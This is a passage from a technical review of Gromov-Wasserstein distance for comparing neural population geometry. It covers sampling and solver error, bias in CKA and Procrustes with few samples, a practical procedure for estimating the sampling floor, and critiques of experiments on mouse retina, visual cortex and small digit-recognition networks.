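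Combining farthest-point sampling, Voronoi weights and the conditional-gradient solver gave the best estimates for all three pairs. For the two pairs that include the circle, the estimates were very accurate by 200 points, but the entropic solver was still somewhat biased. For the sphere and the 3-sphere, most combinations still had visible errors at 200 points, probably because that is too few to cover a 3-sphere well.

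Someone recording from a brain can't use the best combination, farthest-point sampling with Voronoi weights, because both require a dense supply of points from the population. An electrode yields one set of neurons, so the results for random points with equal weights apply, and those were generally worse. Researchers studying artificial networks can run a large pool of inputs and choose among them by farthest-point sampling. They would also need the Voronoi weights, because this sampling thins out dense regions and the GW distance depends on density.

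The experiment is also an easy test for two reasons. The (4,2) convention takes a fourth root, so a 10% error in the minimised quantity changes the reported distance by only about 2.4%. The two shapes also always differed, so the results do not show the sampling floor, where the theorems predict the slowest convergence.

### Bad samples and bad solvers

An estimate can be wrong because the sample misrepresents the population, or because the solver missed the best coupling for that sample. A researcher can separate the two by rerunning the solver on the same points from new starting couplings, since any change in the result is solver error. They can also compare a sample with a shuffled copy of itself. The correct distance is zero, so without regularisation, any nonzero result is solver error.

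Aramayo Carrasco, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Challenges of Solving the Continuous Gromov-Wasserstein Problem*, ran a benchmark that helps distinguish these errors. They used 100-dimensional and 50-dimensional versions of word embeddings, which represent each word as a point. They trained three solvers to map one version to the other, using a sample of 3,000 points from each. The two samples contained the same words in a different order in the paired condition, and had no words in common in the independent condition. They also tested mixtures of the two conditions, ran each condition ten times, and scored the maps on 2,048 new words.

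All three solvers did well with paired samples, but their performance dropped sharply as the share of common words fell. With paired samples, the solver only has to undo a shuffle, and the best coupling of the sample is also the correct one. When the samples are independent, even a perfect solver may find a coupling that fits sampling noise. Aramayo Carrasco and colleagues suspect that 3,000 points are too few to capture the geometry of the full vocabulary. If so, sampling is the main cause of the failure, though the optimisation may also be harder.

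Splitting a large dataset into small batches did not help. Three methods that learn from batches failed even when the full datasets were perfectly paired, because random batches separated the pairs. If a researcher draws 500 words from each side of a set of 190,000 pairs, the two batches contain only about 1.3 matching pairs on average.

Aramayo Carrasco and colleagues also built a neural solver that can learn from all 190,000 points. It was the only method that worked with independent samples, but its results varied widely between runs. When they trained it on 3,000 points, it did little better than guessing. Between 42% and 47% of candidate words were closer to its prediction than the correct word was, compared with 50% for guessing.

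In another test, on bone marrow cells, all the solvers performed close to chance even with fully paired samples. Each cell had two kinds of molecular measurement, and the solvers probably failed because the two kinds arrange the cells differently, which neither more cells nor a better solver would fix.

These scores measure whether the solver matches the right points, not whether it gets the GW distance right. Even so, they suggest that results from one kind of point cloud may not carry over to another. When two animals see the same images, the stimuli are paired but the neurons are sampled independently, so a solver that recovers the image pairs may fail to find meaningful matches between the neurons.

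### Comparing small subsets

*Distance-Matrix Wasserstein Statistics for Scalable Gromov–Wasserstein Learning* proposes a statistic, DMW, that avoids searching for a coupling of points. The fast version has four steps.

1. Draw $n$ points at random from each cloud and list the $n(n-1)/2$ distances between them. Do this $K$ times per cloud.
2. Choose a random weight for each position in the list, and reduce every list to one weighted sum.
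3. Sort the $K$ sums from each cloud, match them in order and average the differences.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with $L$ sets of random weights, and average the results.

The full version skips the weighted sums and solves an ordinary transport problem between the two collections of lists. With $n = 2$, each list contains one distance, and the full version is the sorted-distance bound described earlier. With $n = 3$, it compares triangles, which is enough to distinguish the trapezium from the kite. Both shapes contain two triangles with sides $\sqrt2$, $\sqrt{10}$ and 4. The other two triangles in the trapezium both have sides $\sqrt2$, 2 and $\sqrt{10}$, but in the kite one has sides $\sqrt2$, $\sqrt2$ and 2, and the other has sides 2, $\sqrt{10}$ and $\sqrt{10}$. DMW rises from 0 at $n = 2$ to 0.33 at $n = 3$, while the GW distance is 0.87.

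Like the sorted-distance bound, DMW never exceeds the GW distance. The paper also proves a limit in the other direction:

$$\mathrm{DMW}_n \;\leq\; \mathrm{GW} \;\leq\; \mathrm{DMW}_n + 2w_X(n) + 2w_Y(n),$$

where $w_X(n)$ is the average Wasserstein distance between the population $X$ and $n$ random points from it. DMW therefore approaches the GW distance as $n$ grows, but the guarantee can be weak. For two brain regions that each contain two equally common types of neuron one unit apart, $w$ is about 0.18 at $n = 100$. The gap could then be as large as 0.72, slightly more than either region's distance from a single point.

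Larger subsets also make the lists harder to sample, since 12 points have 66 pairwise distances. In a test with noisy circles and ellipses, the gap between DMW and a high-order reference value fell from about 0.031 at $n = 2$ to 0.017 at $n = 12$. But the estimates varied from run to run, and the total error was lowest at an intermediate $n$.

In the speed tests, the fast version handled graphs of 1,000 nodes, while the researchers ran an exact-GW solver only up to 120. Speed is a weaker argument for DMW now that the solver by Houry and colleagues can handle over 100,000 points. DMW was about as accurate as entropic GW, or better, on the four sets of molecular graphs that both methods classified. Methods that use node labels or small structural motifs did better than DMW on all ten benchmark datasets.

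A two-sample test shows how many separate clouds a study might need. When circles and ellipses differed slightly, the test detected the difference in 2.5% of trials with eight clouds per group and 97.5% with 96. If each cloud came from a different animal, few laboratories could run the larger study. When the difference was twice as large, 32 clouds per group were enough to detect it every time.

Drawing more subsets from a recording reduces the random error of the calculation, but not the sampling error from recording a limited number of neurons. That sampling error may affect DMW less than GW. For two recordings of 100 neurons from the two-type population, the average squared DMW at $n = 2$ is about 0.006, compared with 0.062 for the squared GW distance, because a surplus of one type in a sample hardly changes the list of distances. For the same reason, DMW at $n = 2$ is worse at detecting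 real differences in the proportions of the two types.

### Too few neurons and too few trials

Everything above assumes that the distances within each cloud are correct. In a recording, though, the distance between two stimuli is estimated from a small share of the neurons.

Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte, in *When do measured representational distances reflect the neural representational geometry?*, show that squared distances measured from randomly chosen neurons match the true ones on average, apart from an overall scale. They compare this to estimating a nation's average height from a random sample of 500 people. In their simulations, distances from just 50 neurons correlated well with the true distances.

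Unlike correlation, however, the GW distance depends on scale. If one recording has 100 neurons and another has 400 from the same population, distances between stimuli are about twice as large in the second. The GW distance between the two stimulus clouds is then about as large as the GW distance between the first cloud and a single point. Dividing each squared distance by the number of neurons solves this problem.

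Random error remains after this correction. If the difference between two stimuli follows a zero-mean Gaussian distribution across neurons, the squared distance estimated from $Q$ neurons has a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/Q}$, which is 20% for 50 neurons and 4% for 1,139. The error is larger if only a few neurons respond to any given stimulus.

Brain scans pose a different problem, because each fMRI voxel (a small cube of tissue) averages over many thousands of neurons. Suppose each of $M$ voxels gives every neuron an independent random weight $w$. For two activity patterns $x$ and $y$, Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte show that the average squared difference per voxel has the expected value

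$$\mathrm{Var}(w)\,\|x-y\|^2 + \mathrm{E}(w)^2\Big(\sum_i x_i - \sum_i y_i\Big)^2.$$

The second term exaggerates differences in overall activity. If each voxel includes each of 10,000 neurons with probability ½, such differences appear about 100 times larger than equally large differences that leave the overall activity unchanged. Adding voxels does not reduce this exaggeration, but subtracting each pattern's mean across voxels removes the second term exactly if voxels sample neurons at random. Real voxels pool neighbouring neurons, which often have similar preferences, so the correction may be imperfect. In simulated recordings of single neurons, subtracting the mean made the estimates slightly worse.

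Trial noise can make different geometries look alike. The earlier triangle (distances 1, 1 and 1) and line (distances 1, 1 and 2) are 0.47 apart in GW distance. If these are the true responses to three stimuli, and noise adds 9 to every squared distance between different stimuli, the triangle's sides become 3.16 and the distances on the line become 3.16, 3.16 and 3.61. The GW distance between the two shapes falls to 0.21. As a fraction of the triangle's GW distance from a single point, it falls from 0.58 to 0.08.

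Noise can also make identical geometries look different. If only one of two identical triangles has this noise, the GW distance between them is 1.77 instead of zero. In clouds of neurons, noise changes the shape of the cloud as well as its size, because noisier neurons move away from all the others.

Cross-validated distances remove this bias on average. The researcher computes the difference between two responses separately in two sets of trials and multiplies the results, so that independent noise cancels. For nearby points, the estimated squared distance can be negative, in which case it has no real square root. Setting negative values to zero brings back some of the bias, but the version of GW that compares squared distances can use them directly.

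### Small samples with paired stimuli

Measures that use known stimulus pairs, such as CKA and Procrustes, are also biased by small samples, but the bias can go the other way. With few stimuli, they tend to overstate similarity, whereas the GW distance tends to overstate the difference between similar populations.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, demonstrate the problem for CKA with random numbers. They cite an approximation for the score of two unrelated random datasets with $N$ stimuli and $P_1$ and $P_2$ features:

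$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{P_1}\right)\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{P_2}\right)}}.$$

With 720 images and 10,000 features in each dataset, the approximation gives 0.93 even though the datasets are unrelated. A debiased version of CKA stayed near zero in the simulations.

They then compared two image-recognition networks with fMRI and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of people looking at the same images. Ordinary CKA rose across the networks' layers even after they shuffled the order of the images in the brain data, and for MEG the shuffled and correct orders scored the same. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data. With the images in the correct order, it was slightly positive for fMRI but showed no alignment for MEG.

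Shuffling the images is a good control for CKA but useless for GW, which ignores labels. A GW study could instead independently shuffle each neuron's responses across stimuli. This preserves each neuron's range of activity but destroys the joint geometry of the stimuli.

Procrustes analysis has a similar bias because it searches for the best rotation, and with many neurons and few stimuli, some rotation will line up the noise. Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, prove an upper bound on the error per neuron of roughly $N/\sqrt{M}$ for $N$ neurons and $M$ stimuli. Under this bound, doubling the neurons requires four times as many stimuli for the same accuracy. The worst case they constructed requires only twice as many stimuli, so the bound may be too pessimistic.

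They also used real data to construct comparisons whose true similarity was known. The data were recordings from the visual cortex of mice viewing 2,800 images, each shown twice, and they selected the 80 neurons with the clearest signals in each recording. For a true similarity of 0, they compared different neurons' responses to different images. For a true similarity of 1, they compared the same 40 neurons on two presentations of the same images.

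With 400 images, the standard estimate was too high when the true similarity was 0. The corrected estimate was accurate in that case, but it was too low when the true similarity was 1, and its confidence interval covered nearly the whole range. Even with all 2,800 images, the similarity between two separate groups of 40 neurons in the same recording could have been anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.75.

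Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator. They study a related measure that does. It is the distance between the two centred tables of dot products that CKA compares, and they call it CKD. With $M$ shared stimuli and $N_X$ and $N_Y$ neurons, the variance of their estimate of the squared distance is at most a constant times

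$$\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\epsilon + \epsilon^2, \qquad \epsilon = \frac1M + \frac1{N_X} + \frac1{N_Y}.$$

This rate does not depend on the dimension of the stimuli, so the measure avoids the very slow convergence that GW can have in high dimensions. The formula also shows whether an experiment is limited more by its number of stimuli or its number of neurons. With 50 stimuli and 1,000 neurons per system, $\epsilon$ is 0.022, and even unlimited neurons would only lower it to 0.020.

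The squared GW distance has no unbiased estimator that works for all populations. If two populations contain the two neuron types, with fractions $p$ and $q$ of type A, the average of any statistic computed from a fixed number of sampled neurons is a polynomial in $p$ and $q$. But the squared GW distance contains $|p - q|$, which has a sharp corner at $p = q$, so it is not a polynomial. Corrections can reduce the bias but cannot remove it for every $p$ and $q$. When reliable pairs are available, CKD or debiased CKA is therefore a safer choice for a small study, unless the question is whether geometry alone can recover the pairs.

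### A procedure for practice

The procedure below is an inference from these theorems and simulations, not a tested protocol.

1. **Fix the scale.** Divide squared distances by the number of measurements behind them, and use cross-validated distances if there are repeated trials. To compare shape only, also divide each cloud's distances by their root-mean-square value. This prevents differences in the number of units or overall activity from passing as differences in shape, but it can't correct for an electrode that favours one type of cell.

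2. **Use equal numbers of points.** Choose one $n$ for all comparisons, no larger than half the smallest cloud, so that the split in step 4 is possible. Otherwise, a system with fewer recorded neurons may look more unusual simply because its sampling error is larger. Equal numbers do not give equal errors, however, because the error also depends on the shape of each cloud.

3. **Subsample repeatedly.** Draw many subsets of size $n$ from each cloud and report the average GW distance and its spread. This shows whether the result depends on a few points. The spread is not a confidence interval for the population, because all the subsets come from the same recording and overlap. Two random subsets of 320 neurons from a recording of 640 share about 160.

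4. **Measure the floor within each system.** Split each cloud at random into two separate sets of $n$ points, compute the GW distance between them, and repeat with new splits. A distance between systems that is no larger than these values is no evidence of a difference. But a distance above them does not show that two species or brain regions differ, because two animals of the same species might be just as far apart. Only recordings from several animals can settle that.

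5. **Plot the distance against $n$.** Repeat steps 3 and 4 for several values of $n$, such as 50, 100, 200 and 400. If the distance between systems levels off while the floor keeps falling, the difference is probably real. If both fall together, the sample is too small to tell. A flat curve can still mislead in high dimensions. If the distance shrinks like $n^{-1/10}$, doubling $n$ lowers it by only 7%, which is easy to mistake for a plateau.

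6. **Check the solver.** Run every comparison from several starting couplings, keep the lowest value, and compute the lower bound from the profiles of distances. Also compare a subset with a shuffled copy of itself. If the lowest value is close to the bound, solver error is small. If there is a wide gap, either the solver or the bound could be responsible.

Subtracting the floor from the distance between systems can make the estimate worse. For example, the true distance between the population with two equal types and a population in which all neurons respond identically is 0.707, and an estimate using 100 neurons from the first population is typically within 1% of that. The floors of the two populations are 0.22 and 0, so subtracting their average would make the estimate about 16% too low.

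Step 4 splits the points, but a researcher can also split the measurements behind the distances. The effect of each split depends on what the points are.

| What the researcher splits | If points are neurons | If points are stimuli |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Error from sampling points | Error from recording few neurons |
| Stimuli | Error from using few stimuli | Error from sampling points |
| Trials | Random part of the trial noise | Random part of the trial noise |

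Splitting the trials does not reveal the bias from noise. Without cross-validation, noise inflates the distances in both halves by about the same amount, so the halves can agree closely even if both are badly distorted.

A published GW value should come with the type of distance, any rescaling, the weights, the exponents, any root or factor of ½, and the regularisation strength. Readers also need the numbers of points, units, trials and solver starts, and the floor at the same $n$. For the population with two equal types of neuron, a GW distance of 0.15 is below the average floor with 100 neurons per sample but twice the floor with 10,000.

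## Recordings from the retina and visual cortex

Bertram and colleagues used a pipeline from the 2024 study by Dyballa and colleagues to turn each recording of mouse neurons into an encoding manifold, then computed GW distances between the manifolds. Every step of the pipeline changes the distances between neurons, so the GW values depend on the pipeline as well as on the brain.

### From responses to a cloud of neurons

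The retinal recording starts as a three-way table of 1,139 neurons, six stimuli and 1,080 time points (135 for each of eight directions of movement, joined end to end). Each neuron therefore has 6,480 numbers. The pipeline smooths and normalises the responses, then takes four more steps.

**Tensor factorisation** shortens this list. It approximates the response of neuron $n$ to stimulus $s$ at time $t$ as a sum of $R$ components:

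$$T_{nst} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_r\, u_{nr}\, v_{sr}\, w_{tr}.$$

Each component combines a group of neurons ($u$), a set of stimuli ($v$) and a time course ($w$), and $\lambda$ gives its strength. One component might describe neurons that fire briefly whenever bright dots drift past. Firing rates can't be negative, so the method allows no negative entries, and components can only add. The position of neuron $n$ is the list of its values $\lambda_r u_{nr}$, typically 8 to 17 numbers. With too many components, the method splits one response pattern into several, and neurons that respond almost alike can end up on different axes.

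The factorisation also rotates the eight directions for each neuron, so that two neurons that differ only in their preferred direction get the same position. Dyballa and colleagues did this to focus on less explored properties. When they undid the rotation for orientation-tuned V1 neurons that responded mainly to coarse gratings, those neurons formed a ring. The standard cloud lacks this ring, so a GW comparison of two standard clouds can't detect it.

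**An adaptive neighbour graph** then links neurons that respond alike. Dyballa and Zucker argue in *IAN* that neighbourhoods must adapt to the local structure, because real samples are limited and often uneven. Their algorithm first links two neurons if no third neuron lies inside the sphere whose diameter is the line between them. It then repeatedly removes links that look too long for their surroundings. The weights of the remaining links decrease with distance, on a scale set by the local spacing.

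**Diffusion maps** convert the graph back into positions, based on a random walk that steps from neuron to neuron and is more likely to follow strong links. Two neurons get nearby positions if walks starting from them spread over the graph in similar ways. In practice, the coordinates are the leading eigenvectors of the normalised table of link weights, each multiplied by its eigenvalue.

For example, suppose four neurons form two pairs, with a link weight of 1 within each pair and $s$ between pairs. The diffusion map puts the pairs $(1-s)/(1+s)$ apart. If $s$ falls off as a Gaussian of fixed width, this distance is 0.24 for pairs whose responses are one width apart, 0.98 at three widths, and 1.00 at six. Doubling an already wide gap therefore hardly changes the cloud, but filling the gap changes it a great deal. A GW distance between such clouds mostly reflects whether groups of neurons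 are separate, and much less how different their responses are.

**Multidimensional scaling** finally reduces the 20 diffusion coordinates to ten. Because the input distances are Euclidean, this rotates the cloud of points and drops the directions in which it varies least. Bertram and colleagues used only the first three dimensions for some of their GW comparisons. Dyballa and colleagues estimated in their 2026 study of the Allen Institute's recordings that the manifolds of visual cortex have between five and six dimensions, so three probably leave out some of the structure.

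The pipeline also complicates the question of sample size, because the theorems described earlier assume that the distance between two neurons does not depend on which other neurons the researcher recorded. Here it does, since removing neurons changes the components, the links and the eigenvectors. If the software scales each eigenvector to length 1, as is common, doubling the number of neurons also shrinks the whole cloud by a factor of $\sqrt 2$. In the example above, replacing each pair with four identical neurons would reduce the distance from 0.98 to 0.69.

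### Clusters in the retina, a continuum in V1

Dyballa and colleagues recorded 1,149 ganglion cells, which carry the retina's output to the brain, from three mouse retinas placed on an array of 519 electrodes. The cells formed clusters. Ganglion cells of one type cover the visual field like tiles, so the researchers tested whether the clusters were cell types by locating the patch of the visual field to which each cell responds. They did this with a flickering checkerboard that was not used to build the manifold. Within a cluster, the patches were arranged like tiles. The mouse has about 40 types of ganglion cell, but the researchers did not expect exactly 40 clusters, because the electrodes pick up some types more readily than others.

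The 640 neurons from the primary visual cortex (V1) of 15 awake mice formed a continuum. Along one path through the cloud, neurons that respond to every stimulus gradually give way to neurons that respond only to gratings moving in a particular direction.

Pooling 15 animals could blur clusters if the animals differ, so evidence from another method is useful. In *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict how individual neurons respond to images or films. Such a network learns a list of weights for each neuron, which serves as a profile of its function. The researchers added a training term that pulls these profiles into a chosen number of clusters. If the neurons really come in types, separate training runs should find the same clusters.

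In the marmoset retina, the agreement between runs was 0.96 on a scale where 1 means identical clusters and 0 means chance, and the clusters matched known cell types almost perfectly. In mouse V1, the extra term roughly doubled the agreement, but no number of clusters between 5 and 60 stood out. Strengthening the term made the clusters look cleaner in plots but worsened the predictions. Nellen and colleagues conclude that mouse V1 probably lacks discrete functional types.

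In 2026, Dyballa and colleagues reported continuous manifolds in V1 and five higher visual areas. They use "continuous" to mean only that the cloud of points has no clearly separated clusters, and they can't rule out that other stimuli would reveal such clusters.

### Half the neurons, the same grouping

Bertram and colleagues tested whether the contrast between retina and V1 persists when the pipeline uses fewer neurons. They rebuilt the manifolds with 50%, 75% and 100% of the neurons and with 10, 15 and 20 components, then computed the GW distance between every pair of point clouds. Their methods section lists 18 conditions per dataset, but three fractions and three component counts give nine, so 18 must be the total for both tissues.

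The clouds grouped by tissue. The retina remained clustered and V1 remained continuous in all conditions.

| | 50% of neurons | 75% of neurons | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | About 570 | About 854 | 1,139 |
| V1 | 315 | About 472 | 630 |

The researchers limited each cloud to 1,200 points, but every cloud had fewer, so the limit had no effect and GW compared clouds of different sizes. The difference in size alone doesn't explain the grouping. A cloud made from half of the retinal neurons has about 570 points, close to the 630 of the full V1 cloud, but it still grouped with the other retinal clouds.

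However, some of the similarity within each tissue arises because the 50% sample is part of the full recording, whereas the retina and V1 recordings share no neurons. The recordings also differ in more than tissue, since the retinas were in a dish and the V1 neurons were in awake animals that could run. GW distances between the three retinas would show how far apart separate recordings of the same tissue are, but Bertram and colleagues do not report them.

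The test also covers only a twofold loss of neurons. If the sampling floor of a five- or six-dimensional cloud falls as slowly as the general bound allows, halving the sample raises it by 12% to 15%, which would be easy to miss in a plot dominated by the difference between retina and V1. Researchers therefore can't use this result to decide whether they can compare a recording of 1,000 neurons with one of 100. Small samples could also lose whole clusters. The clustering algorithm in this test ignores groups of fewer than 25 neurons, so it would usually miss a type with 40 cells in the full recording when only half the neurons are kept.

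Larger samples can cause problems too. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, applied the pipeline to an artificial network that predicts the responses of mouse visual neurons. For one layer, clouds of 2,000, 4,000 and 5,000 units looked alike. But going beyond 2,000 units made clusters harder to separate in the diffusion maps.

### A hundred neurons, spread out or in clumps

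In another experiment, Bertram and colleagues compared two ways of choosing about 100 neurons from a population. For the sample they call "continuous", they picked 50 neurons by farthest-point sampling and added each one's nearest neighbour. For the "clustered" sample, they picked ten neurons the same way and added each one's nine nearest neighbours. These names describe the selection, not the tissue, since the full retinal cloud is itself clustered.

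They compared each sample with the full population and averaged the scores over five random starting points. The table gives some of the results.

| Recording | RSA, spread out | RSA, clumped | CKA, spread out | CKA, clumped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| V1, gratings and moving dots or lines | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Allen V1, gratings | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
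| Allen lateral visual area, gratings | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Allen V1, natural film | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Bertram and colleagues describe such scores as near the ceiling, which overstates an RSA of 0.73. But they are right on their main point, that neither measure gives the clumped sample a lower score. In the retina, RSA even gives it a higher one. One possible reason is that farthest-point sampling tends to select unusual neurons, which make up half of the spread-out sample but only a tenth of the clumped one.

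The researchers name one exception among the measures based on stimuli. For gratings in the Allen V1 data, the average score of a classifier that guesses each stimulus from the five most similar responses dropped from 0.80 to 0.20. The standard deviation was 0.40 in both cases, the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with those averages, so practically every run must have scored 0 or 1. That makes the drop one from four successes in five runs to one in five. A Fisher exact test gives a p-value of about 0.21, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

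GW similarity did separate the samples, and was significantly higher for the spread-out ones in all the settings Bertram and colleagues compared. It equals one minus the GW distance between a sample and the full cloud, with that distance normalised as before by the full cloud's distance from a single point.

The Allen recordings include five visual areas, each tested with gratings and a natural film. The film results are harder to interpret because neurons with receptive fields in different parts of a scene effectively receive different stimuli. Dyballa and colleagues left natural scenes out of their manifolds for this reason. Two neurons with the same function could be placed far apart in the manifold because one's receptive field covered a tree and the other's covered the sky.

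### How much the selection decides

Farthest-point sampling chooses neurons so that no part of the cloud is far from one of them. A good GW score is therefore likely from the start, by the stability bound given earlier.

We can estimate the size of this effect for neurons spread evenly along a line of length 1. Suppose a spread-out sample has two neurons at each of 50 evenly spaced places, and a clumped sample has ten neurons at each of ten evenly spaced places. Matching each neuron in the population to the nearest occupied place gives a root-mean-square mismatch of the spacing divided by $\sqrt 6$. The line's distance from a single point is $1/\sqrt 6$, so the GW similarity is at least one minus the spacing, or 0.98 for the spread-out sample and 0.90 for the clumped one. These bounds differ because of the samples' spacing, not because of any biological difference.

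A random sample of 100 neurons from the same line also scores about 0.90 with this kind of matching, so in one dimension ten clumps represent the population about as well as a random sample does. In five or six dimensions, ten clumps would probably do worse because they would cover much less of the space. Bertram and colleagues report RSA and CKA for random samples but not GW similarity, so it is unclear whether their clumped samples score unusually badly or their spread-out samples score unusually well.

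The selection doesn't guarantee the result, though, because GW also depends on density. In the earlier example, 98% of the population's neurons are at one place and 2% at another. A sample with equal numbers from both places covers the cloud perfectly but has a GW similarity below −1, while a sample taken entirely from the larger group scores 0. Spread-out samples scored higher in every setting here, so the sparse regions of these clouds were not so extreme that sampling them too heavily cancelled the benefit of covering them.

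### Samples of 1%, 5% and 10%

Bertram and colleagues also chose neurons by their activity, ranking them by how much each contributed to the first principal component, the pattern that explains the most variation in the population's activity. They then took the top or bottom 1%, 5% or 10%. Both kinds of sample occupied only a small region of the encoding manifold.

The top neurons largely reproduced the RSA and CKA scores of the full population, sometimes with just 1% of the neurons, while the bottom neurons scored much lower. GW similarity was also higher for the top neurons than for the bottom ones, but the difference was smaller than with many other measures, so GW is not always more sensitive.

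Here too, the choice of neurons favours one kind of measure. Choosing neurons that dominate the first principal component favours RSA and CKA, because those neurons also contribute a lot to the distances between stimuli that RSA compares and to the dot products in CKA. Choosing neurons by their coverage of the encoding manifold similarly favours GW, so neither experiment compares the measures neutrally.

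The smallest samples, at 1%, contain about 11 neurons from the retinal recording and about six from V1. Six neurons have only 15 distances between them. They are also too few to build a manifold of their own, so the comparison must use their positions in the full cloud. The top and bottom samples can be compared fairly because they have equal numbers of neurons, but comparing a 1% sample with a 10% sample would mix the effect of size with the effect of selection.

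The statistical test for GW used 12 pairs of samples, from three sample sizes in each of four datasets, and gave a p-value below 0.05. These pairs are not independent, because the top 1% of neurons also belong to the top 5% and the top 10%. With only one pair per dataset, the same test could not give a two-sided p-value below 0.125, even if all four datasets agreed. Two of the four datasets also come from the same Allen recordings of V1.

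### The case for the measure

Bertram and colleagues argue that GW detects something that matters biologically. In the retina, position on the encoding manifold corresponds to cell type, so a sample from a few regions leaves out most types. Ten clumps, each within one cluster, could contain at most ten of the mouse's roughly 40 types. Yet the clumped retinal sample had a CKA of 0.98 with the full population, so a researcher who relied on CKA alone might conclude that the sample represented the whole retina well. This is a good argument for examining the neurons as well as the stimuli, regardless of how GW scored the samples.

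The argument is weaker for V1, where no known cell types show which parts of the continuum a sample must include. The researchers' direct evidence linking differences in encoding manifolds to differences in function comes from small networks trained to recognise digits.

They recommend GW as a complement to RSA and CKA, which they still consider informative about how well a population's activity can be read out. They used GW to measure how well samples cover their own manifold, and say they have not yet validated it against known circuit differences between a brain and a model. It is also not yet known how GW behaves in more diverse settings.

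The ordinary Wasserstein distance may be enough to measure coverage, because a sample and the population it comes from share the same coordinates. It can compare them directly, without the non-convex search for the best coupling that GW requires. Among these experiments on recordings, only the test with 50%, 75% and 100% of the neurons needed GW, because it compared manifolds that the researchers had built separately. That test's only comparison between different animals was between retina and cortex, which is an easy case.

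## Experiments on trained neural networks

Researchers can train an artificial network to organise its units in a chosen way and see whether the GW distance changes, which they cannot do with the neurons of a mouse. Bertram and colleagues did this with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Other researchers have used GW to group the layers of a network and to choose the parts of a larger model.

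### A digit classifier with clustered units

The network has two convolutional layers, which scan an image with small filters, and a final layer that scores the ten digits. The layer before the scores has 800 units, and these are the points of the encoding manifold. Bertram and colleagues trained 20 baseline networks from different random seeds on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of digits. They trained another 20 with an extra loss that makes units with the same preferred digit respond alike:

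$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} \frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} -\log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{j \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_j/\tau)}.$$

Here $z_i$ lists unit $i$'s responses to a batch of 256 images, scaled to length 1. The set $P(i)$ contains the other units with the same preferred digit, called its partners, and $A$ contains every unit that has a partner. The loss falls as partners become more alike and other pairs less alike. With $\tau = 0.07$, raising the dot product between two units by 0.1 multiplies their exponential by about four, so small differences in similarity strongly affect the loss. The factor $\lambda$ weights this loss relative to classifying digits correctly, and the main comparison uses $\lambda = 10$.

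The researchers then recorded the responses of all 800 units to 500 test images, 50 per digit. They built encoding manifolds with the pipeline they had used for the mouse recordings. They used RSA, CKA and Procrustes to compare how the networks arrange the 500 images.

| Measure | Between baseline networks | Clustered against baseline |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
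| Procrustes $R^2$ | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| GW similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |

Only the drop in GW similarity was significant (p < 0.001). Accuracy stayed close to 98.5% in both groups.

A sweep over $\lambda$ compared each network with a baseline network:

| $\lambda$ | RSA | CKA | Procrustes $R^2$ | GW similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.970 |
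| 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.941 |
| 1 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.943 |
| 5 | 0.982 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.706 |
| 10 | 0.968 | 0.982 | 0.981 | 0.466 |
| 50 | 0.897 | 0.936 | 0.925 | 0.284 |

The other measures also fall, but later and by less. At $\lambda = 50$ all three are below their averages between baseline networks, so a researcher who compared them with those averages would notice a difference without GW. They are sometimes sensitive in larger networks too. When the researchers sampled units from a network that predicts mouse visual responses, RSA was 0.88 for spread-out samples and 0.75 for clumped ones.

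The digit experiment uses all 800 units, so it has no error from sampling points. The researchers did not vary the number of units or images. Larger networks require selecting a subset of units. A vision transformer has 151,296 candidate units per layer under their definition, and they kept the 2,000 with the highest activation. This leaves out the less active units, so a GW distance computed from the selected units would depend on the selection rule as well as the number kept.

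### What a similarity of 0.5 means

For a cloud $X$ and a reference cloud $R$, the GW similarity from the sampling experiments on mouse neurons is

$$\mathrm{GW}_{\text{sim}} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{GW}(X, R)}{\mathrm{GW}(R, \text{point})}.$$

The score is 1 if the clouds are isometric and 0 if $X$ is as far from the reference as a single point is. Only the reference appears in the denominator, so swapping the two clouds can change the score. The table below shows this for two imaginary networks with four units each, responding to images a and b.

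| | Specialised: a | Specialised: b | Graded: a | Graded: b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The specialised units form two pairs of coincident points, and the pairs are $\sqrt 2$ apart. The graded units form a square with sides of $\sqrt 2$. The best coupling places each pair along one side of the square, which gives a GW distance of $\sqrt{2 - \sqrt 2} \approx 0.77$. The root-mean-square distance is 1 in the specialised cloud and 1.41 in the graded one. The similarity is therefore 0.46 if the graded network is the reference and 0.23 if the specialised network is. In the digit experiment the baseline is the reference, and the score of 0.502 would probably change if the other network were the reference.

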